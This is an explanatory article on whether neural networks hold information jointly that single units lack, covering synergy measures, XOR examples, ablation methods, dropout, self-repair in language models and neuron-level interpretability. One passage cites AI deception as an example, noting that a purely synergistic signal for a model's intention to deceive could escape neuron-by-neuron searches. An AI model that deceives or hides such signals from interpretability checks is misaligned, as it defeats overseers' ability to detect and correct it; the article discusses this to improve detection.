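# Testing whether a neural network computes something its individual units do not: emergence measures, ablation and known systems

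## The question, and what "emergence" means in it

A neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network does something useful, such as recognising a face or continuing a sentence. Anyone who has the program can read every weight and intermediate number, but may still be unable to say how the network reaches its answers. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. Much of its work studies one unit at a time. Researchers look at what makes a neuron respond, or switch it off and see what the network can no longer do. Some researchers suspect that this approach misses information held in the joint state of many units and in no single one. They call such information emergent and have proposed ways to measure it.

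The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR), a function of two bits that equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose two fair coin flips set the bits. Seeing only one of the bits doesn't help someone guess the XOR, because it still depends on the other coin, but the two bits together determine it. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on a scale where a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. Each input alone has 0 bits of mutual information with the XOR, and the pair has 1 bit.

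The input bits here are the units, the parts that an analysis treats as indivisible. In a large network, the units might be neurons or bigger components containing many neurons. The answer is the target, the quantity being predicted. A whole-network variable is any quantity that depends on the joint state of all the units, such as their average or the network's output.

A network can compute XOR with two hidden units between the inputs and the output. An "either" unit switches on when at least one input is 1, a "both" unit switches on when both are, and the output unit subtracts "both" from "either". Each hidden unit carries about 0.31 bits about the answer, because one of its two states settles it (if "either" is off, the XOR must be 0). Together these add up to 0.62, so at least 0.38 of the 1 bit is available only from the pair. A single input therefore carries no information about the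 answer, a single hidden unit carries some, and the output unit carries all of it, so a claim about emergence in a network means little unless it specifies the units and the target.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that several sources give about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is shared by the sources, unique information comes from only one source, and synergistic information is available only from sources taken together. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, illustrate all three with two witnesses to a crop theft. Both saw the animal swim, which is redundant information. One saw a beak and the other saw fur, which are unique details. The thief's identity, a platypus, is synergistic information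 because it can be worked out only from both accounts together. XOR is purely synergistic, with no redundant or unique information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) defines redundancy differently from Williams and Beer but also finds XOR purely synergistic, which is reassuring because rival definitions often disagree on more complicated examples.

### Three claims in one

In the journal *Patterns*, Tolle and colleagues write that researchers still struggle to explain complex computations in artificial networks, even though they can observe a network completely and deactivate its neurons to see what each contributes. They suggest that one reason is that the information relevant to a computation may be held in groups of neurons, or in the whole network, rather than in single neurons.

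That suggestion can mean that no single unit carries the information, that the units interact to produce it, or that the network uses it. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A hundred noisy neurons, each with a weak hint about the answer and making independent errors, can do far better together than any one of them. Yet jointly they carry no more information about the answer than the sum of what they carry separately. Pooling hints is an ordinary way for a group to outperform its members, and Tolle and colleagues allow for it alongside synergy. Outperforming every unit is therefore not enough to show that a group exceeds the sum of its units.

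Synergy is distinct from interaction. The two coins in the XOR example carry the bit synergistically without interacting. A unit that copies its neighbour does interact with it, but the result is redundancy.

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) describes a stranger case, in which a string of bits changes at random except that its parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) tends to persist. Suppose there are two bits and a 90% chance of keeping the parity. From 00 the string moves to 00 or 11 with a probability of 45% each, and to 01 or 10 with 5% each. Each bit on its own is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so knowing the whole present state does not help to predict either bit's next value. The present parity, however, provides about 0.53 bits of information about the next parity. The paper describes this as a collective property that persists while the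 elements do not interact. That is correct about what individual bits predict, but less convincing about mechanism. The paper states the rule for the whole string, and two bits set by separate coin flips could not reliably keep their parity, so any machine that carried out the rule would have to coordinate them somehow.

Use is the hardest of the three to establish, and synergy alone is no evidence for it. For example, two neurons might hold fair, independent random bits that every later layer ignores. Together they carry 1 bit of synergistic information about their XOR, as any two such bits do, but the network never computes the XOR and its output doesn't depend on it. An analyst who is free to choose the target can find unused synergy like this almost anywhere.

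*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a property. Under "Information", the pattern must correlate with the property well enough for a separate program to read the property off. Under "Use", removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Tolle and colleagues concede that their experiments on reservoir computers, a type of network, do not prove that emergence causes good performance.

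### Other things people call emergence

Most readers will have met the word in work on large language models, where an emergent ability is usually one that small models lack and large models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition as a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 1% of the problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A follow-up study found that some such jumps turn into smooth improvement under a more gradual scoring rule, though others doubt how far that result extends. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) use the word for sudden jumps like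 these.

Synergy need not involve growth or sudden improvement. The XOR network, for example, has three working units and never grows. Krakauer and colleagues point out that sudden improvement need not be emergent either, since a program may fail until its last piece is in place and then work.

They would reserve the word for cases where a network forms simpler internal variables that predict its behaviour without most of the underlying detail, much as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. This is a respectable sense with a long history in physics, but it requires compression, and XOR discards nothing about its two inputs that a single unit could not also discard. The term "causal emergence" is more confusing, because two research groups define it differently. Erik Hoel and colleagues use it to mean that a coarser description of a system makes the effects of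 interventions easier to predict. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues use it to mean that a whole-network variable predicts the system's future beyond what the units predict separately. In the second group's usage, "causal" normally means only "predictive", unless the data come from suitable interventions.

Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong emergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, weak emergence is compatible with the view that physical facts determine all other facts, and strong emergence is not. Strong emergentists typically hold that wholes have fundamentally new causal powers. In C. D. Broad's 1925 version, nobody could deduce the properties of the whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other arrangements.

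Nothing in a neural network looks like strong emergence, since anyone with the weights and an input can calculate the output. Rosas and colleagues say their theory concerns predictive power, not whether a phenomenon can in principle be explained. On the usual account of weak emergence, the only way to find out what a system will do is to simulate it in full. Their theory doesn't match that account either, because it counts XOR as emergent even though XOR takes one line to work out.

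### How the parts can fix everything and still fall short one by one

The units can completely determine a whole-network variable even though the variable carries predictive information that no unit has on its own. Rosas and colleagues require the variable to be supervenient, meaning that it adds nothing to a prediction once someone knows the full state of the system. Its extra predictive power appears only in comparison with units considered separately. In the two-bit parity example, someone who knows both bits learns nothing new from the parity, but someone who knows only one bit gains 0.53 bits of information about the next parity by learning the current one.

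Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, add that the two relations concern different times. The units fix the variable at each instant, while the variable's predictive power concerns what happens later. This distinction helps, but treating the units separately matters more, since the inputs to an XOR gate show the same pattern with no passage of time.

Rosas and colleagues use the phrase "irreducible causal power", which is stronger than the definition supports. The definition only requires that the power be irreducible to units taken singly, or in groups up to a size that the analyst picks. Mediano and colleagues note that most results at the time of their review used the lowest setting, at which information held by a single pair of units already counts. A positive result at that setting could come from two neurons out of a billion, so it does not show that the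 network as a whole is doing anything collective.

The result also depends on how the analyst divides the system into parts. Mediano and colleagues show this with XOR by replacing the two input bits with a new pair, the XOR of the bits and the first bit. The new pair holds the same information, since either pair can be recovered from the other, but one "unit" is now the XOR output, so the synergy has become unique information. They regard this as proper behaviour for a theory about parts and wholes, because the relation should change when the parts do. It is more troublesome for someone studying a trained network, where the right division into parts is not given in advance.

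### Why it matters for interpretability, and the case against

If the strong form of the claim, which includes use, is true of some trained network, then a catalogue of what each neuron does would be incomplete. For the XOR inputs, the catalogue would list one unit as holding the first bit and another as holding the second, each with zero correlation with the answer. Every entry would be accurate, but none would show that the two units together determine the answer.

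He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that the history of neuroscience shows this is a practical worry. Neuroscientists found that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain how a brain computes, and even the full wiring map of a tiny worm did not explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour. One of their examples is deception by AI systems, where they ask whether a model's representations of the truth and of an intention to deceive are located in particular components or spread across the network. If the signal were purely synergistic, a search through the neurons one at a time would find nothing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that there was no signal. The XOR example does not show how much of a real network can be understood one neuron at a time, which has to be tested empirically.

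The objection to all this is that a serious explanation of a machine always covers how its parts are organised, as well as what they are. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, define a mechanism as parts whose organisation gives rise to the behaviour of the whole, and contrast it with a mere aggregate, whose properties are sums of its parts' properties. On their account, every mechanism is more than the sum of its parts, in an ordinary sense. Two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists the three most cited definitions of mechanism, and all of them mention how the parts interact or fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the same requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. On this view, describing the "either" and "both" units and the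 subtraction that joins them explains the XOR network completely, and calling the result emergent adds no understanding.

In principle this seems right. A full account of the units and their interactions would also account for any synergy among them. But nobody has such an account for a network with billions of weights, even though everybody with access has the wiring. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this position as complete formal knowledge of the system with an incomplete understanding of it. In Povich and Craver's terms, this is epistemic emergence, which comes from the limits of what people know or can represent, and they find it unmysterious. It is still a practical problem for researchers, who fall back on labeling single neurons and removing units one at a time. Synergy can make both methods fail. A measure that showed where they will fail would be useful even to someone who thinks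 the philosophical question is settled.

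## Start by removing units: what ablation shows and what dropout does

The most direct way to find out whether a trained network depends on a unit is to switch the unit off and see what gets worse. This is called ablation, or lesioning in neuroscience. A researcher first measures how well the intact network performs on a set of inputs. The researcher then holds the output of one or more units at a value that doesn't depend on the input, leaving the weights unchanged, and runs the same inputs again. The fall in performance is the measured importance of the removed units. Ablation is a sensible first test because it requires only access to the network and provides evidence about use, the hardest of the three claims about emergence to establish.

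### What to put in the unit's place

The next layer still needs a value in place of the removed unit's output, so the researcher has to supply one. Common choices are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, and its value on another input drawn at random (resampling). A more targeted method uses the value from an input that differs in only one respect. For example, to find the components that handle grammatical number, a researcher can run a language model on "The key" but replace a component's value with the one it had on "The keys" (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*).

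The small XOR network, whose output is "either" minus "both", shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. If any result above one half counts as a 1, the intact network gets all four possible inputs right. With "both" held at zero it gets three right, and with "either" held at zero it gets two, which is no better than guessing. By this measure, "either" looks twice as important as "both". But if the researcher instead holds each unit at its average (0.75 for "either" and 0.25 for "both"), the network gets three right in each case, so the two units look equally important. This result is more sensible, because the two units carry equal amounts of information about the answer. Zero is a misleading replacement for "either" because the unit is zero only when both inputs are off, so holding it there gives the output unit the signal for that particular input.

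Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the unit's information about the input, and spoofing is harm from misleading information in the replacement value. They minimize spoofing by replacing the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or resampling must be spoofing.

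Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to supply "John". The components were attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of ordinary neurons. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the average. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing came from the choice of zero. The choice of replacement also changed how components ranked in importance. When each ranking was compared with one obtained by taking values from sentences with different names, the rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing and 0.91 for the best constant.

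No simple rule for choosing the replacement value holds for every network. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, silenced a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model that predicted the next token (a word or part of one) correctly 60% of the time when intact. Accuracy fell to 51% when they replaced each neuron's value with its most common one, 50% with its average and 48% with zero, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random or machine-generated text. In an image model, the choice among the first three made no significant difference. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that averages did more damage than zeros in networks that classify images, perhaps because many units in such networks are at zero much of the time. If a ranking of units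 changes with the replacement value, it partly reflects that value, so it makes sense to try at least two.

### One unit or several

Removing one unit at a time has another problem, which no choice of replacement value can fix. Two systems of two units each illustrate it, with performance scored from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). In the backup system, either unit can do the job alone. In the joint system, the job needs both units, as XOR needs both of its inputs. The score is v(12) with both units working, v(1) with only unit 1, v(2) with only unit 2, and v(none) with neither.

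| | v(12) | v(1) | v(2) | v(none) | Cost of removing one unit | Shapley value of each unit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Joint system | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |

Removing either unit alone from the backup system doesn't change the score, so neither seems to matter, although removing both drops the score to 0. In the joint system, removing either unit drops the score to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two drops add up to twice the original score. Removing a single unit from a joint code therefore does lower the score, often sharply, but the drop doesn't show whether that unit does the whole job by itself or is one of several necessary parts.

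Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide credit among units. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when units are added one at a time, starting from none, across all possible orders. In the backup system, the first unit added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, while in the joint system the reverse is true. Averaged over both orders, every unit in both systems gets one half, so Shapley values divide the credit fairly but don't distinguish the two systems.

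The interaction term, v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none), distinguishes the backup system from the joint system by comparing the pair's performance with that of each unit alone. It equals 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the backup system and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the joint system.

Interaction in performance and synergy in information are different quantities, so a researcher who wants to know about both has to measure both. A positive interaction can occur without synergy. Suppose unit 1 copies an input bit, unit 2 copies unit 1, and the output copies unit 2. Removing either unit breaks the chain, so this relay has the same four scores as the joint system and an interaction of +1. Yet each unit carries the whole answer, so the information is entirely redundant. The XOR network's hidden units show that synergy can also occur without interaction. With averages as replacements, the network scores ½ with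 either unit alone (75% accuracy, where 50% is guessing) and 0 with both removed. The interaction is therefore 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0, even though part of the information about the answer is available only from the pair. With zeros as replacements, the same network has an interaction of +½.

The number of combinations is also an obstacle. A layer of ten neurons has 45 pairs and 1,024 possible sets. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Mueller and colleagues call testing each neuron individually straightforward, and testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n neurons less tractable but still possible in theory. Testing all combinations is infeasible for any network of practical size. Even testing every pair may not be enough, because if three units hold copies of the same information, removing any one or two of them does not impair performance. Researchers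 usually compromise by removing units cumulatively, in random order or in order of some score, but each ordering tests only a small fraction of the possible sets.

### Dropout changes what the network learns

Dropout is easy to confuse with ablation because it also switches units off, but it does so during training, whereas ablation tests a trained network. At each training step, dropout switches off each unit with some probability p, and training adjusts the network to work with units missing. All the units normally work again when training ends. Because dropout treats all units alike, it doesn't show which ones a function depends on.

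Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, note that researchers have also used dropout to estimate how confident a network is and to help interpret it. They urge caution about these uses because dropout does not weaken all effects equally.

If a joint code's effect depends on k units together, it survives a training step intact only when dropout leaves all k on. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of dropping each unit. At p = 0.5, an effect survives 50% of the time if it needs one unit, 25% if it needs two and 6.25% if it needs four. (The text of Lengerich and colleagues' paper gives 12.5% for four units, but its formula gives that figure for three.) They prove that dropout multiplies the average contribution of a k-way interaction by (1 − p)ᵏ. The result is exact when the effect is a product that becomes zero if any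 of its parts does. XOR has this form if the two bits take the values −1 and +1, because their product is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ.

The same factor applies to learning. On average, dropout multiplies the weight updates due to a k-way interaction by (1 − p)ᵏ. At a dropout rate of p = 0.5, a four-unit code learns at one-sixteenth of its normal rate, while a single-unit code learns at half. This holds for hidden units as well as inputs.

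Dropout's penalty on interactions is usually desirable, because there are so many possible interactions and most of those a network finds in a small dataset are spurious. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on pure noise with 25 input features, and dropout suppressed the high-order patterns most. They say the penalty effectively cancels the growth in the number of possible interactions, but that looks too strong. With 25 features there are 12,650 possible four-way interactions and 25 single effects. Multiplying each count by its survival probability at p = 0.5 still leaves about 791 four-way interactions and 12.5 single effects.

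Dropout does harm when the interaction is real. Another experiment added a category to a collection of news texts, and this category was the correct answer whenever k extra random features all exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 to 0.25 to 0.125 as k went from one to three. Comparisons of synergy between two networks should therefore check that both had the same dropout, or any difference in synergy may only reflect a difference in training.

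### Removing neurons in order of synergy

Proca, Rosas and colleagues used both dropout and ablation, but treated them separately, in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (*PLoS Computational Biology*, 2024). Their first experiments used networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. Some networks learned COPY, which outputs the first of two input bits and ignores the second, and others learned XOR. They trained ten networks for each combination of task and dropout rate (0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5).

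The study measured synergy using pairs of neurons in a layer as the sources and the joint state of the whole next layer as the target. It sorted each neuron's activity into three bins and counted how often each combination occurred. Under the minimum mutual information rule, a pair's synergy is the information the two neurons together carry about the target minus the information the more informative neuron carries alone. The main results express synergy and redundancy as shares of the total information, so one share can rise only if another falls.

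Dropout raised redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks, as expected from the survival argument, because information that is also stored elsewhere survives the loss of a neuron. The abstract of the preprint by Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) lists this increase as a main finding, but the journal abstract omits it. Dropout also reduced the redundancy and synergy coming from the input in COPY networks, which learned to ignore the useless second bit, but not in XOR networks, which need both bits.

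They scored each neuron by its average synergy with the others in its layer, then set neurons to zero one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic, and measured performance throughout. Performance fell more when the most synergistic neurons were removed first, especially for XOR. Training with dropout protected the COPY networks, which kept working until more than half their neurons were gone, but the XOR networks stayed sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons. The pattern also appeared with twenty neurons per layer and with a different definition of redundancy.

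This is good evidence that the synergy score picks out neurons the network needs, but weaker evidence that it needs them because they are synergistic. A dead neuron, stuck at one value for every input, has zero synergy with every other neuron, so it ranks last, and removing it does no damage. Any score that put dead neurons last would do fairly well on this test. The paper reports no comparison with the natural controls, which would rank neurons by plain mutual information or by how much their activity varies. Proca and colleagues offer three possible explanations: synergistic neurons may carry more information in total, they may be necessary for combining inputs, or their information may be more fragile because losing one source spoils it. They leave separating these to future work. They also removed neurons only by setting them to zero, so some of the damage may be spoofing.

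The other two sets of experiments measured synergy without removing any neurons. In Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world, an agent stood on a platform with barriers around it. A wall stood for 0 and a cardboard box for 1, and the XOR of these bits determined whether the reward lay in front of the agent or behind it. The agents learned by trial and error, again with two layers of ten neurons. Synergy rose when agents that had learned two-bit XOR went on to a three-bit version, but not when only the platform got longer. Proca and colleagues conclude that the extra source of information drives the increase, and the longer platforms are a good control for the effect of learning something new. The agents never fully mastered the three-bit task, so the rise in synergy did not depend on mastering it.

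The tests on NeuroGym, a collection of tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, used recurrent networks, whose hidden state feeds back into itself and acts as a simple memory. Each network had ten hidden neurons and had to decide which of two signals was stronger. The signals arrived through one of two channels, and in some tasks the other channel carried distracting signals. Each network learned two tasks, which used either the same channel or different channels, and was trained on them either one after the other or mixed together.

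When the tasks used different channels, mixed practice produced higher accuracy and synergy than sequential practice, because networks that learned the tasks in sequence partly forgot the first. When the tasks shared a channel, the order of practice made little difference. With mixed practice, synergy was also higher for tasks on different channels than for tasks on the same one. The design rules out the simplest explanation for this association, that two tasks always produce more synergy than one, but it doesn't show that the networks used the synergy to do both tasks. The abstract's claim that performance "critically relies on synergistic neurons" rests only on the logic-gate networks, which are tiny and have just four possible inputs. Researchers have since tried the same kind of removal on attention heads in language models.

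### Larger networks have backups

Work on larger networks had already shown that the effect of removing a unit is hard to predict from the information it carries. Morcos and colleagues removed units cumulatively, in random order, from three image classifiers, and found that networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks that had learned real ones. They also tested whether removing a unit does more damage if the unit responds mainly to one class of image. The correlation between this selectivity and the damage from removal was 0.095 for a small network that reads handwritten digits and −0.428 for a larger network trained on small colour photographs. Results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also captures small amounts of information about many classes.

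The backup and joint systems suggest two explanations for a weak correlation between how much information a unit carries and how much removing it hurts performance. A unit can carry the whole answer but be safe to remove because another unit carries it too. A unit can also be necessary even though it carries no information about the answer by itself, like an input to XOR. Many units of either kind could produce a weak correlation, so it is not evidence for joint codes in particular.

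Later studies complicated the result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some single units matter a lot for particular classes, which an average over all classes can hide. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the single-unit finding, but in which cumulative removal suggested that selective units do help. Redundancy is the likely reason the two kinds of removal gave different results.

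Morcos and colleagues also tested how well dropout protects a network against the removal of units. They trained networks on random labels with dropout at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. These networks withstood removals up to about the fraction dropped in training, and beyond that their accuracy fell quickly. A network can perform well under dropout by keeping just enough copies of each piece of information, and training does not reward extra copies.

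Language models can compensate for a removed layer even when they were trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, and the total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers remove the layer. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more than before. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

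Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same thing for single attention heads, across several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

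Some of this compensation does not come from a backup copy. McGrath and colleagues found that some later blocks of neurons normally lower the preferred word's score, and lower it less when the word has less support. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to normalisation, a step that divides the model's internal signal by its overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the others makes the signal smaller, so the division magnifies what remains. Either process can make a head look dispensable even though no other component holds the same information. Interactions therefore do not measure redundancy when they are negative, or synergy when they are positive.

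Compensation is a serious problem when ranking components by single removals, because the components whose loss is best made up for by others will appear least important. Measuring each component's direct effect as well helps to catch these cases, and so does removing the suspected backups at the same time.

### What removal can settle

We can't tell from a statistic computed on recordings of some units whether the rest of the network uses them. In the earlier example, every later layer ignores the two neurons' random bits, so removing both neurons doesn't change the output. If we add connections so that the network outputs the XOR of the two bits, the neurons' recordings and synergy stay the same, but removing the neurons now eliminates the whole score.

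If performance falls even when a unit is fixed at Li and Janson's best constant, the value that does the least damage, then no fixed value can replace the unit, and we can be fairly confident that the network was using the way the unit varies with the input. An unchanged score after a single removal is much weaker evidence that the network wasn't using the unit, because other units may act as backups. But if removing a whole group doesn't lower performance, the network can perform as well without that group on the inputs tested.

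Removing a unit can show that a network uses it without showing what the unit does. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it may make a language model less likely to choose "is" over "are", so a researcher could mistake the neuron for part of the model's grammar. Similarly, removing transistors from a microprocessor can suggest functions that no transistor has. Removal also can't show that the information in use is joint, because the relay and the joint system give identical scores under every possible removal. Telling them apart requires measuring what each unit carries.

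## Choose the units, the whole-network variable and the target

A researcher testing for emergence has to choose the units, the target they should carry information about, and a whole-network variable to compare them with. The result depends on all three choices, but the theory doesn't determine any of them. The mathematics works equally well for neurons, layers or arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and Rosas and colleagues accept any function of the whole state as a whole-network variable.

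### One system, two verdicts

Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the target is their product. This is XOR with different labels, so neither unit alone carries any information about the product, while the pair carries 1 bit. We can also describe the pair by its sum and difference.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Product | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
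| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is 0 whenever the product is −1, and the difference is 0 whenever the product is +1. If we treat the sum and difference as the units, each one alone carries the full bit. This change of units turns synergy into redundancy, although the new units hold the same information as the old ones (adding them and halving gives unit 1, and subtracting them and halving gives unit 2). A score that subtracts the information each unit carries from the information the whole carries would go from 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

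Apart from a change of scale, taking the sum and difference rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Smaller rotations show that the precision of the readings also matters. After a rotation of one degree, each new unit takes four slightly different values, one for each row of the table, so an exact reading of either unit determines the product. Coarser readings lose these small differences. If we sort each unit's values into three bins of equal width, the unit carries 0 bits about the product until the rotation reaches about 27 degrees, and the full bit from there to 45.

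Mediano and colleagues consider it appropriate for a theory of parts and wholes to depend on how the system is divided, so the reason for preferring one division has to come from outside the theory.

### Neurons, directions, heads and layers

The best reason for choosing neurons as the units is that most networks apply a simple function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two neurons hold 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If ReLU were applied to their sum and difference instead, which are 0 and 2, it would change neither, and converting back would give 1 and −1. Applying the function to rotated units like these therefore gives a different network. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The existence of such a basis is a fair answer to the complaint that synergy between two neurons is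 only an artefact of how someone divided up the network.

This answer fails in some parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer's attention heads and blocks of neurons all read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their outputs to it. No function acts on the stream's numbers one at a time. If someone rotated the stream and adjusted every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would give the same outputs. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because a rotation doesn't change the stream's overall size, and neighbouring weights can absorb any separate scaling of each number. Synergy between two coordinates of the stream therefore depends on axes that the model's behaviour does not determine. Training may still favour some axes, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*,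 mention unusually large values along single coordinates as indirect evidence.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the place of measurement matters. The researchers looked for small sets of units that could make Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, match verbs to their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons, read just after the function applied to each neuron separately, than when they were coordinates of the same blocks' output, read after a weight matrix had mixed the neurons. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the gap.

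Many researchers prefer to use directions, which are weighted sums of neurons, as units. They often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Much evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode concepts along directions. But directions are awkward units for a test of emergence, because a researcher who can choose them freely can make synergy disappear by treating the right combination of neurons as one unit. The sum in the table is such a direction, and it is enough to determine the answer by itself.

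Directions may not have fixed meanings either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one.

Attention heads are less arbitrary units than the axes of the residual stream. Each head separately computes which earlier words to draw on, so the architecture sets the boundaries between heads, even though the axes inside a head are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. But large units hide any synergy inside them. If both of the random ±1 values are in one head, that head carries the whole bit. Layers are the extreme case. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, the state of the last hidden layer fixes the output, so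 that one unit carries all the information about the output and several layers can't hold any of it only jointly. Neurons are therefore a sensible default inside blocks of neurons, and heads are a sensible default for attention, though it would still be worth repeating the measurement with units of another size.

### How much single neurons carry

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that individual neurons mean anything, and in 2023 the common view was that they mostly don't. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the most natural unit of a network's computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

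The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The slight overlap between directions does limited harm because only a few concepts are active at once. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can look mixed for other reasons. For example, a network may represent no more concepts than it has neurons, but along rotated axes, like the sum and difference above.

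Superposition alone is not evidence for emergence. In a toy case, two neurons represent three concepts, exactly one of which is active at a time. Concept A sets the neurons to 1 and 0, B sets them to −0.5 and 0.87, and C sets them to −0.5 and −0.87. The second neuron is enough to identify the active concept because it takes a different value for each, so there is no synergy about which concept is active. In a bigger and noisier network, each neuron might provide only a weak hint, but pooled hints need not be synergistic either.

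Several studies from 2026 argue that neurons are much easier to understand than the superposition account implies. They measured different things, so it helps to consider their results separately.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) looks mainly at what makes neurons fire. It reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and that apparently unrelated jobs usually develop from one another during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on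 how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Even so, they differ greatly from the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project judged interpretable in 2023.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still fire for unrelated reasons on different prompts. One neuron in Llama adds the name "John" when the prompt is about who wrote a Gospel, and also when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can be distributed across many neurons and still be found by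 examining neurons one at a time.

Arora and colleagues tested which neurons are enough for a network to choose between singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that choice, kept the top ones, and held the rest at their average values. About 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each word position) preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing those 200 did almost as much damage as removing everything. The removal test would have revealed backup neurons elsewhere that could produce the same behaviour. The result is strong, but it covers one grammatical behaviour on sentences built from four templates.

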